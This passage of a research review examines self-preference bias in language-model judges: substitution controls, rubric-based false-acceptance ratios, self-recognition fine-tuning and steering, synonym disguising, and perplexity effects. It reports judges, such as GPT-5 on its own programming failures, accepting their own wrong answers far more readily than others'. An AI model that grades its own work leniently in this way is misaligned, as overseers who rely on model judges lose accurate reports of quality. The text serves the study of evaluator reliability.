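Roytburg and colleagues designed a control for this. Suppose a judge answered B to a multiple-choice question and the correct answer is C. Given its own solution and a correct one from a reference model, it votes for its own with probability 0.55. The experimenters then find another model that also got the question wrong, put that model's solution in place of the judge's, and ask again. If the judge votes for this wrong solution with probability 0.50, then only the remaining 0.05 can be due to the judge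 having written the first one. For each question, the difference is

$$\Delta = P(\text{judge picks its own wrong answer}) - P(\text{judge picks the substitute's wrong answer})$$

with the same correct answer as the alternative both times. If several models failed the question, the experimenters average over them. They present each pair in both orders and use a paired test to check whether the mean difference is above zero.

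They applied this control to reproductions of four earlier studies, including both Chen papers, with 37,448 comparisons in total. The control removed 89.6% of the measured harmful self-preference, and they attribute the removed portion to the judge's uncertainty on hard questions. The figure is an average over 50 combinations of judge and task, and some of the reductions exceed 100% because the judge preferred the substitute's wrong answer to its own. Counting those as 100% would lower the average to about 85%. The average also omits four combinations in which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judged news summaries and favored the substitutes by 18 to 23 percentage points. Of all 54 combinations, 28 still showed a statistically significant preference for the judge's own answers after the control.

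These are some of the results for mathematics problems (MATH500) and multiple-choice questions (MMLU). The last column is the judge's average probability of voting for its own wrong answer minus that for the substitute's:

| Judge | Task | Own wrong answer | Substitute's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH500 | 48.1% | 49.6% | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH500 | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
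| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH500 | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU | 53.9% | 51.1% | +2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |

On MATH500 the effect nearly disappeared. It was zero or negative for seven of the 11 judges, and only Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B still significantly favored their own answers. The size of the 72B model's preference is uncertain because the estimate comes from only 20 wrong answers. More of the effect remained on MMLU, where seven of the 11 judges significantly favored their own answers. These included all five Qwen2.5 models, whose preference grew with model size, from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 19.3 for the 72B model.

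The control also reverses the earlier finding that larger judges are less biased. Roytburg and colleagues reused the published answers from *Beyond the Surface*, including those in which Qwen2.5 models of different sizes compete with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The 0.5B model, which had the alarming DBG score, voted for its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time and for other models' inferior answers at almost exactly the same rate, so it was apparently guessing. The gap between the two rates was 3.3 points for the 7B model, 9.2 for 14B and 11.9 for 32B. Small judges mostly can't tell which answer is better. Larger ones can, but they seem more likely to choose the worse answer when it is their own.

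"Uncertainty" may not be the right name for what the control removes. To support the name, Roytburg and colleagues measured the entropy of the judge's vote, which is 1 bit for a 50–50 split and 0.47 bits for 90–10. Across their experiments, the average entropy for a judge's own wrong answers had a correlation of 0.85 with the average for the substitutes, so judges were about as unsure in both cases. But the control can't distinguish uncertainty from confident belief in something false, because a judge with such a belief would also treat the two wrong answers alike if both contained the same mistake.

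When a model ranks its own answers, the general judging errors that a quality control removes from the measurement may matter more than the self-preference that remains. Qwen2.5-72B gave other models' wrong MMLU answers a 43% chance of being preferred over correct ones, which can't be due to authorship. There is no reason to expect the model to get better at rejecting wrong answers when it wrote both, whereas a constant bonus for its own answers would cancel out.

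### How good are the substitutes?

The matching guarantees only that the judge's answer and the substitute both lose to the reference answer, so one may contain a subtle error while the other is obvious nonsense. Such a difference in quality probably explains part of the odd result for news summaries, since the substitutes for GPT-4 came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and may have been better. On open-ended tasks, other models also decided which answers were inferior, so the matching depends on how accurate their judgments were.

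Roytburg and colleagues ran several checks. Judges and their substitutes had similar overall win rates, with a correlation of 0.85. Leaving out substitutes from the judge's own family made little difference. They also tried stricter matching on the three tasks with checkable answers, first using only substitutes with the same wrong final answer, then only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy:

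| Judge | All substitutes | Same wrong answer | Two closest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | +12.8 | +7.9 | +7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +11.6 | +11.8 | +3.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.4 | +13.5 | +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.6 | −1.9 | −3.8 |

The results mostly agree in direction, but their sizes vary too much to call them consistent, as the paper does. The figure for Llama-3.3-70B, for example, varies sixfold. The finding that some judges favor their own errors seems fairly secure, but "10% of the original effect" is only a rough estimate.

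Comparing two solutions that reach the same wrong answer best separates the causes of self-preference, because mistaking that answer for the correct one can't favor either solution. Any remaining preference must come from the text leading to the answer, whether its reasoning, its wording, or something by which the judge recognizes it as its own. These can all vary among samples from one model, so the remaining preference isn't necessarily the same for every sample.

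### Newer models and newer designs

Several 2026 studies find clear self-preference in current models. It is unclear whether they would still find it if they controlled for quality by comparing the judge's verdict on its own failure with its verdict on an equal failure by another model on the same question.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* instead keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge. On 620 questions from practicing physicians, judges placed their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher among the eight answers than the other judges did. All eight judges favored their own answers, by 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B up to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the scoring criteria hardly changed the average, which was 1.26 on a subset of 100 questions. Naming the model behind each answer lowered it slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 on a subset of 200. In simulated consultations with patients, the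 average was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places depending on the length of the conversation.

Because all the judges rank the same text, this design rules out the explanation that a judge's answers are better, but it doesn't rule out poor judgment. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would put its own at 4.5 on average, and if the other judges placed that answer seventh, its bias would be 2.5 places. The small effect for Qwen 3.8 27B, whose answers came last overall, could therefore be noise of this kind. Random ranking can't explain the effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, which placed its own answers at about 1.7 on average. The other judges placed them at about 4.7, so random ranking would barely have moved them. The other judges' rankings also limit how large a bias can be. Claude Opus 5 had a bias of 0.97 places, but the others already placed its answers near second, so its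 bias could hardly have been more than 1.

Even GPT-5.6 Sol's preference for its own answers might be a matter of taste. A model presumably writes the kind of medical answer it considers best, and it might rank another model's answer just as highly if it were written the same way. The study doesn't include similarly written answers from other models, so it wouldn't pass the control. Physicians also haven't finished reviewing the answers, so it isn't known which judges were closer to the truth.

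Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, come closest to passing. Their judges go through a list of yes-or-no criteria, called a rubric, instead of giving an overall verdict. For programming problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, each criterion is a test that the program must pass, so the right verdict is known. They compare false acceptance rates:

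$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{false acceptance rate for the judge's own failures}}{\text{average false acceptance rate for unrelated models' failures}}$$

GPT-5 wrongly accepted 128 of its own 337 failures, or 38%, but on average only 1.9% of unrelated models' failures. This ratio of 20 was the highest in the study. Eight of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. However, the ratio can be misleading when the rates are high. Llama 4 Maverick accepted 78% of its own failures and 58% of the others', a 20-point gap but a ratio of only 1.34.

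GPT-5 rarely fails, so the failures it does have may be unusually hard to spot. To test this, Pombal and colleagues compared it with one model at a time and kept only criteria that both models had failed. They did the same with HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people:

| GPT-5 compared with | LiveCodeBench, all failures | LiveCodeBench, shared failures | HealthBench, shared failures |
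|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B | 5.5 | 7.1 | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 1.46 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 19.1 | 12.3 | 1.44 |

Roytburg and colleagues used nearly the same control, and the effect remained. The programming figures are imprecise because each comes from only 209 to 247 shared failures, and the first could plausibly lie anywhere from 3.9 to 23.5. Two programs can also fail the same test for different reasons. If GPT-5 misread the problem when it wrote its program, it may misread it again as the judge and miss its own error, while easily spotting a different bug in Qwen's program. The ratio would then reflect a repeated misreading rather than an authorship effect.

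Other judges had less consistent results. On HealthBench, six of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1 and four had ratios clearly below it. GPT-5 was about 4.6 points out of 100 more lenient toward its own answers than toward models in general. HealthBench has no objective answers, so the reference was a majority vote of five models, including one from OpenAI. Excluding the OpenAI model raised GPT-5's ratio from 1.54 to 1.67. On IFEval, a test of following instructions that a program can check, self-preference was considerably stronger when judges compared two answers directly than when they checked criteria one by one.

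Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compare answers of roughly equal quality. Two strong models rate every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers count as tied if their average ratings differ by at most 0.25. The researchers then measure how often a judge picks its own answer from tied pairs and subtract a baseline measured on pairs that contain none of its answers. They tested 20 models and found that more capable ones were often no less biased. Asking judges to compare the answers on separate criteria reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

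The baseline makes this method similar to the substitution control, though it doesn't concentrate on wrong answers. A small bias also affects the choice between candidates most when they are nearly tied. But the two raters differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, twice the gap that counts as a tie, so some of the supposed ties must be between answers that differ in quality. People who grouped 1,000 deliberately difficult answers by quality agreed with the method on 79.8% of pairs.

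*PRIMEAPE*, the multilingual benchmark, only partly controls for quality. It subtracts the excess preference that control judges show, which removes preferences that models share, but it doesn't replace a failed answer with an equally bad one.

### Favoring relatives

Self-preference doesn't depend strictly on authorship, since it often extends to answers from other models made by the same company. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found this bias in Claude and GPT judges, but not in Llama or Mistral judges. In the medical study, judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did.

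That figure includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it doesn't directly show how much the judge favored its relative's answer. If 1.27 is a plain average over the two kinds of ranking, we can estimate from it and the 1.22 for own answers that judges ranked their own answers about 1.4 places higher than judges from other families did, and their relative's about 1.2 places higher. Most of the effect would then come from something the two models share, such as style or a standard for what a good medical answer contains.

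Pombal and colleagues found an even clearer case. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, accepted its own programming failures six times as often as those of unrelated models, but it accepted GPT-5's nine times as often. Favoring its own work can't explain why it was more lenient toward GPT-5's. Perhaps GPT-5's mistakes are harder to find, or the two models miss the same mistakes because they were trained similarly.

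### Does reasoning before the verdict help?

One remedy is to have the judge reason step by step before it decides (chain-of-thought judging). Wei-Lin Chen's group reported that this reduces harmful self-preference, but later results are mixed. Chen and colleagues compared three models built on Qwen2.5-32B. An ordinary chat version had a DBG score of 2.6 points, while two versions trained to reason had scores of 0.6 and 4.8. When Pombal and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its default to high, its accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% to 92% and its self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.63, although the uncertainty ranges for the ratio overlap.

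Roytburg and colleagues repeated their substitution test with reasoning and called the benefit inconsistent. The judge's extra preference for its own wrong answers was smaller with reasoning in 11 of the 15 combinations of judge and task, but for Qwen2.5-14B on MATH500 it rose from −2.8 to +18.4 points. The comparison is rough because the two sets of runs have different numbers of wrong answers.

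The MMLU results show why a smaller bias doesn't necessarily make a better judge. These are the average probabilities of voting for a wrong answer over a correct one, on questions that the judge itself got wrong:

| Judge | Own answer, no reasoning | Substitute's, no reasoning | Own answer, with reasoning | Substitute's, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.5% | 35.2% | 46.0% | 58.2% |
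| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4% | 42.1% | 68.2% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8% | 42.5% | 48.1% | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.0% | 47.1% | 69.6% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.6% | 50.5% | 69.3% | 59.0% |

When the judges reasoned, the gap between own and substitute answers shrank or reversed, mainly because all five judges became more likely to accept the substitute's errors. On these questions they did worse than chance even when no answer was their own. A plausible explanation is that the judge solves the problem again while reasoning, reaches the same wrong answer as before, and then prefers whichever solution agrees with it. This kind of mistake can still determine which answer the judge picks when it wrote every candidate, even if it has no preference for its own work.

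## Whether models recognize their own text and favor it for that reason

Some judges favored their own wrong answers over equally wrong answers from other models. They may have recognized their own text and scored it higher because it was theirs. When a model ranks its own samples, such recognition affects the ranking only if some samples look more like its own work than others.

### The summary experiments

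The claim that recognition causes self-preference goes back to Panickssery and colleagues. They took 1,000 articles from each of two news datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which include summaries written by people. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 chat model each wrote one summary of every article at temperature 0. To test recognition, they showed a model the article and two summaries, its own and one by another model or a person, and asked which it had written. To test preference, they asked the model which summary was better. They ran each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities.

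When shown two summaries, GPT-4 identified its own with 73.5% accuracy. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also scored above 50%, but Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from those written by people. When the models saw one summary at a time, only GPT-4 could distinguish authors to any useful extent, and it very rarely identified any summary as its own, even when it was. Swapping the order of the two summaries reversed GPT-4's preference in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%, so Llama 2's scores mostly reflect small shifts in probability rather than firm choices.

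The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify the summary each model had written, using examples from 500 of the articles. On the other 500 articles, both models now recognized their own summaries more than 90% of the time. They also favored their own summaries more, although the training examples never asked about quality. Across the fine-tuned versions, self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition, and training on one dataset had the same effect on the other.

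### The argument for a causal link

The case that recognition causes preference has six steps:

1. Models can recognize their own text, at least when they can compare it with another text.
2. They favor it beyond its merits. If two models agreed on which summaries were better, their average preferences for their own would add up to 1. The actual sums were higher, so on some articles both models must have favored themselves.
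3. Training that improves recognition also strengthens the preference.
4. Better writing doesn't explain this. Judges gave the fine-tuned models' summaries an average preference of only 0.46 over the original models' summaries, so the training hadn't improved them.
5. Fine-tuning in general doesn't explain it either. The researchers trained other versions to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, to always answer "1", or to answer at random. These versions fell on the same line as the ones trained to recognize themselves.
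6. Information about authorship can change the verdict. When the researchers labeled each summary with its source and swapped the labels, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary that was wrongly labeled as their own. This happened on XSUM but not clearly on CNN/DailyMail, and not with Llama 2.

Panickssery and colleagues describe their results as initial evidence that models favor their own text because they recognize it. They say the correlation doesn't prove this, and that proving it would take tools for looking inside models that didn't yet exist. They also point out a limit of the control tasks. If a model recognizes its own text by its wordiness, training it to judge length could raise both recognition and preference without counting against their hypothesis.

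The control tasks also leave open another explanation. The recognition and preference questions show the same two summaries and ask for the same kind of reply, "1" or "2", so a model that has learned to give the number of its own summary might keep doing so when asked about quality. The control tasks can't rule this out because none of them taught a model to pick its own summary. The swapped labels can't either, because they show how a judge reacts when told who wrote each summary, not whether it can tell by itself.

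St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, repeated the training with newer models and a different judging format. They fine-tuned three open models to recognize their own text, then had them rank their own answers alongside other models' answers to 805 instructions. With the most effective training format, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher, and Qwen 3.0 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower in five of seven training conditions. After the researchers trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim Qwen's text as its own, it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher.

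They take this as evidence that preference follows authorship and not just style. But GPT-OSS hadn't written Qwen's answers, so its preference followed the authorship it had learned to claim. Repeatedly rewarding a model for picking Qwen's text may also make it prefer Qwen's style, whatever question it is asked. The effect was largest when the training format most resembled the judging task, which fits that explanation. The experiment does show that training a model to claim a kind of text can make it rank that text higher, but not whether models do this without such training.

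The evidence from the original models is weaker than it first seemed. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their substitution control to the two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favored the substitutes over their own inferior summaries, which leaves no excess preference for recognition to explain. However, the samples were small, between 59 and 173 summaries, and the substitutes may have been better. Roytburg and colleagues didn't test the fine-tuned models, so the result doesn't apply to them.

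### Picking the better text instead of one's own

A model that can't tell which of two texts it wrote may pick the one it considers better as its own. It would then appear to recognize its own text whenever the other text is worse. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, found this pattern in a test modeled on banks' security questions. Ten models wrote questions meant to help them recognize their own answers. All ten then answered the questions without being told their purpose, and each model had to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

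When asked which of two answers it had written, Claude 3 Opus picked its own over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 picked its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. A model that couldn't recognize its own text would score about 50%, so GPT-3.5 must have been mistaking the stronger model's answers for its own. Most models ranked the answers in a similar order, which resembled public leaderboards. The overall pattern stayed the same when the researchers asked models which answer they preferred instead. Some models exceeded 90% on particular questions, but often because their answers had a telltale opening, refusal or format.

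This weakens the argument from correlation. If models answer "which did you write?" by deciding which text is better, recognition and preference scores will rise and fall together even if neither causes the other. St. Amand and colleagues found that when models compared two texts, one score accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in the other, depending on the type of task. When they judged one text at a time, the figure ranged from 4% to 75%.

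Perceived quality doesn't fully explain self-recognition, however. St. Amand and colleagues used Elo ratings, which summarize how often people prefer a model's answers, to estimate how well each judge would recognize its own text against that of an equally strong rival. In the most common format, with two texts in one prompt, 21 of 23 judges scored above 50%, 17 of them clearly. The researchers didn't control for length, so some of this remaining ability may come from judges picking the longer text as their own.

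Length matters a great deal in programming. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, had models pick their own solution from two Python programs for the same problem. Across 14 combinations of judge and rival, accuracy had a correlation of 0.93 with how often the judge's own program was the longer one. These are six of the combinations:

| Judge | Rival | Judge's own program is longer | Judge picks its own |
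|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | 97% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 81.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 47.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | 33% | 31.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 | 6% | 30.5% |

GPT-5's score of 81.9% is weak evidence of self-recognition, because always picking the longer program would have scored 97.5%. When the models saw one program at a time, their accuracy was between 49% and 58%, after a correction for how readily each model claims authorship.

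Barkhordar and Thapa then removed comments, documentation and type annotations from the programs and replaced variable names with neutral ones, which left the programs working. Of the 12 recognition results they retested, ten were now indistinguishable from guessing, and the other two followed a remaining difference in length. A classifier trained for the purpose could still tell who wrote which program in most pairs, so the programs contained information about authorship that the models weren't using.

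The same cleanup also removed the only clear self-preference in the study, Claude Haiku's preference for its own programs. That preference apparently depended on surface features like comments and formatting, even though the prompt had told the judges to disregard them. Haiku may have recognized its own programs, or it may have favored well-documented code regardless of who wrote it.

Newer models aren't necessarily better at naming a text's author. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on essays, stories and explanations. When choosing from a list of all ten, the models named the right author 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as random guessing (10%). For texts of about 500 words, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. The models' written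 reasoning often linked good writing to those families.

That reasoning also shows why a "no" doesn't always mean the model failed to recognize its text. In one case GPT-5 leaned toward "no" on the grounds that claiming authorship without certainty would be wrong. In another it ruled out GPT-5 as the author because GPT-5 supposedly hadn't been released yet. Answers to a direct question therefore reflect caution and outdated knowledge as well as recognition, and a model could respond to the style of its own text while denying that it wrote it.

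### Recognition inside the model

One way around this problem is to examine a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, began with ordinary recognition tests. The model seemed surprisingly good at telling its own text from other models' text, but its texts were often longer. When the researchers cut all texts to the same length, most of this ability disappeared, though the model could still distinguish its text from human writing. It didn't seem to rely on perplexity, although doing so would have helped. The correlation between perplexity and its choices was never above 0.16.

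The ability of models to recognize their own text seems to come from the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. When judging one text at a time, the chat model scored between 52% and 66% on four datasets, while the base model scored about 50% on all of them. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that the chat model learned its own style during this training.

They then took cases in which the chat model had correctly identified its own text and human text, and calculated the average difference between its activations in the two cases, which defines a direction in activation space. Adding this direction to the model's activations at certain layers made it claim to have written every text, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them. Removing the direction reduced the model's claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%, which suggests that the model normally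 uses it. The researchers could also change which of two texts the model claimed by adding the direction only while it was reading one of them.

It is less clear that the direction represents authorship in particular. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, and those that activated it least were unpleasant or technically complex. The direction may partly measure how much a text sounds like a chat assistant, which would explain why the model can distinguish its own text from people's but hardly from other assistants'.

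Ackerman and Panickssery changed what the model claimed to have written, but they didn't check whether this also changed which text it considered better. That check would test whether recognition causes self-preference much more directly than a correlation does. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) applied steering to self-preference, but it derived its steering directions from examples of justified and unjustified preference, not recognition. It can therefore show whether steering changes the preference, but not whether recognition causes it. According to Mahbub and Feng, the steering also reversed about half of the judgments in which a model had rightly preferred its own answer.

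Other work confirms that information about authorship is available inside models. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) trained classifiers on the activations of several models as they read news summaries, and the results stayed largely the same from the second layer onward. It also found that perplexity can be a misleading sign of authorship, since Ministral-3-8B-Instruct tended to assign lower perplexity to summaries written by people than to its own. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model might recognize its output by checking it against its own earlier intentions. This would be of little use to a judge that reads the candidates in a fresh prompt, because it would have no earlier intentions to check.

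### Disguising the author

If recognition causes the preference, making an answer harder to recognize should reduce it. Mahbub and Feng tested this with QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words. Each model chose an answer and gave a short reason for it. The judge then compared its own answer with another model's in both orders, and the researchers dropped cases where its choice changed with the order. They focused on the harmful cases, where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right.

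In these cases, recognition and preference had a correlation of 0.63. This has the same weakness as the earlier correlations, because a judge that believes its wrong answer is right has a reason both to prefer it and to claim it. So the researchers intervened. They had another model, Llama-3.3-70B, replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Five main judges recognized themselves less often after this change and made fewer mistakes. The same happened with four additional judges:

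| Judge | Picks the correct answer, original | Picks the correct answer, synonyms | Recognizes its own, original | Recognizes its own, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The synonyms could have affected the verdicts simply by making the answers worse. Mahbub and Feng therefore showed 500 of the original and altered answers to people, who found no difference in quality. They also had the judges compare altered answers written by other models. Altering a judge's own answers changed its verdicts much more than altering another model's answers did. This is good evidence that something about a judge's own wording influences its verdict.

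The synonym result is weaker evidence that recognition causes the preference. Mistral-Small-24B picked out its own answer only 8% of the time, yet it preferred its own wrong answer in about 73% of the harmful cases, and synonym replacement helped it most. (The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the recognition tests covered all cases, not just the harmful ones.) Similarly, in the programming results, rewriting code in a different style raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy against GPT-3.5 Turbo from 23% to 55%, while its self-recognition stayed at about 14%. If recognition were the main cause of the preference, we would expect it to fall whenever the preference does. The programming percentages probably come from only 22 programs, though, so they don't prove much.

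After the synonym substitutions, three of the four additional judges still preferred their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. Much of that preference may be unrelated to authorship. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to QuALITY, Llama-4-Scout gave its own wrong answers a 35.3% chance of winning, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Two smaller judges favored the other models' wrong answers by 6.5 and 7.6 points.

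Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the differences in style altogether by having each judge paraphrase the other model's answer. The judges recognized their own answers more often and preferred their own wrong answers more, even though both answers were now in the judge's own words. The researchers attribute this to the judge relying on content instead of style and picking the answer it agreed with.

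Mahbub and Feng also separated the influence of the answer from that of the reason by swapping the reasons, so that the judge's answer appeared with the other model's reason and vice versa. The three stronger judges became more likely to accept the other model's correct answer when it came with their own reason. The two weaker judges became less accurate. Mahbub and Feng conclude that strong judges favor their own wording even when it supports an answer they had rejected. But strong models probably also write better reasons, which would make the correct answer more convincing to any judge.

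The paraphrasing experiment comes closest to what happens when a model chooses among its own samples. When a model does this, all the candidates are in its own words, and it has to tell right answers from wrong ones by their content. Under similar conditions, the judges in the experiment became worse at rejecting their own mistakes. However, they had produced only one of the two answers they compared, whereas a model choosing among its own samples has produced both and may agree more with the one it gives more often.

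### Whether some samples look more like a model's own

Panickssery and colleagues used one summary per model for each article, so they never tested a choice between two summaries by the same model. Their data do show that recognition varies from text to text. For GPT-3.5 before fine-tuning, they compared its confidence that a summary was its own with its confidence that the summary was better. The correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.41 on XSUM and 0.37 on CNN/DailyMail. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.41 means that the two measures put about 70% of pairs of articles in the same order.

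The correlation compares different articles, and on each article the judge compared its own summary with someone else's. It therefore doesn't show whether a judge ranking several summaries of one article might favor the one that looked most like its own work. A poor rival summary would make the judge more confident about which summary was its own and which was better, even if its own summaries all looked equally typical. Panickssery and colleagues say that their control experiments can't support a causal claim about individual texts.

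Asvin G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, measured the probability that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct would claim authorship of different kinds of its own text. For ordinary one-sentence summaries, the average was between 0.85 and 0.88 at all temperatures up to 1, but fell sharply at temperatures of 2.5 and above. When the model had written in character, the average ranged from 0.89 for a librarian to 0.05 for a pirate, so a model can deny writing its own text if the style is unusual enough. The model also claimed text it hadn't written, with about the same probability for its base model's summaries as for its own.

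Suppose a judge's bonus is 2 points multiplied by this probability. The bonus would then differ by 1.68 points between the librarian and the pirate, but by only 0.06 between probabilities of 0.85 and 0.88. Candidates for selection normally come from one prompt at a moderate temperature, which is much closer to the second case. However, these probabilities are averages over about 30 summaries each, and individual samples may differ more. Ackerman and Panickssery found some variation among texts written by Llama3-8b-Instruct. The model was more likely to identify a text as its own when the text activated their recognition direction more strongly, but the correlation was only about 0.11 on one of their datasets.

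Pombal and colleagues come closest to linking such variation to judgments. They asked nine open models whether they had written each of their own outputs, then calculated the self-preference ratio separately for the outputs that a judge recognized as its own and those it didn't.

| Benchmark | Recognized as its own | Not recognized |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 1.01 | 0.78 |
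| IFEval (following instructions) | 1.16 | 1.09 |

In programming, judges were lenient toward the failures they recognized and strict toward the ones they didn't. But recognition may not be the cause. A program that looks correct is easier for a judge to accept and also easier to claim as its own, as Davidson and colleagues' results suggest. The figures also pool nine judges whose individual ratios in programming ran from 0.83 to 5.97. If the judges with high ratios claimed most of their outputs and those with low ratios claimed few, the pooled figures for recognized and unrecognized outputs would differ even if recognition made no difference to any single judge. The recognized and unrecognized outputs also answer different questions, so judges never chose between them.

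Nobody appears to have published a direct test. Such a test would take two samples from one model for the same question, equally good or equally wrong, measure how strongly the model identifies each as its own, and check whether it picks the one it more strongly identifies as its own. Researchers could make this an experiment by using Mahbub and Feng's synonyms to change two words in one sample and checking whether the judge's preference shifts toward the other. The samples would have to match in quality, because if a model identifies whichever answer looks best as its own, its preference for that answer may only reflect the answer's quality.

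## Preference for familiar wording

A judge could favor its own answers without recognizing them. Wataoka and colleagues proposed that self-preference is only a side effect of a general preference for low-perplexity text.

If familiar wording explains self-preference, a judge's verdicts should depend on perplexity more strongly than people's do. And if two texts have the same perplexity for the judge, it shouldn't matter which of them the judge wrote.

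### The perplexity curves

Wataoka and colleagues tested both predictions on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, each with a human vote. For each pair, they computed the difference between the judge's perplexity for answer A and for answer B, given the user's prompt. They sorted the pairs into bins by that difference and calculated how often the judge and the human voters picked A in each bin.

Suppose a judge's perplexity is 4 for answer A and 7 for answer B, a difference of −3. If the judge picks A in 70% of the pairs in the bin around that difference and people pick it in 60%, the judge favors the familiar answer by 10 percentage points more than people do. In bins where A is the more surprising answer, the same judge would pick A less often than people do, so its rate of picking A would fall more steeply than theirs as the difference increases. People may also prefer low-perplexity text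 to some extent, since garbled text is both surprising and bad, so only the judge's extra steepness counts as bias.

The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which left six open models. Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B, Koala-13B and a 12B OpenAssistant model favored lower-perplexity text more strongly than people did, but Dolly and StableLM did not.

To test the second prediction, they drew each judge's curve twice, once for pairs that included its own answer and once for pairs written entirely by other models. The two curves were similar for the same four judges. At a given difference in perplexity, these judges were about as likely to pick another model's answer as their own, so authorship itself can explain little of their self-preference.

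However, the analysis leaves out GPT-4, which showed the largest self-preference in the study. As a partial substitute, Wataoka and colleagues had Llama 2 and Llama 3 models judge the same answers, and all of them responded to perplexity more strongly than people did. But the dataset had no human votes on answers by these Llama models, so the experiment couldn't compare how they judged their own text with how they judged other text. The paper also doesn't estimate how large a gap between the two curves could have gone unnoticed.

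Length may explain part of Wataoka and colleagues' result. The first tokens of a text are usually the hardest to predict, so short texts tend to have higher perplexity, and judges tend to favor long answers. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) reports an extreme case, the one-word story "Silence", which had a perplexity of about 490 when scored without its writing prompt. Wataoka and colleagues included the prompt, which should remove much of this effect, but their bins don't hold length constant.

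One proposed explanation for judges' preference for familiar text is that a high-perplexity answer may come from a subject the judge knows poorly. This explanation doesn't fit GPT-4 very well, because in the cases examined, GPT-4 and people mostly disagreed about style, such as whether to state caveats before answering.

### Familiarity in ratings of single texts

Two other papers from 2024 found a similar pattern when judges rated one text at a time. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 rate summaries of 100 news articles, with 16 summaries per article. Human experts had already rated the same summaries. The researchers then calculated the average perplexity of the summaries that received each rating, and of the articles behind them. These are the results for coherence:

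| Rating | Summaries, rated by GPT-4 | Summaries, rated by experts | Articles, rated by GPT-4 | Articles, rated by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 8.32 | 7.67 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 8.09 | 7.73 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 7.72 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 6.51 | 7.63 |

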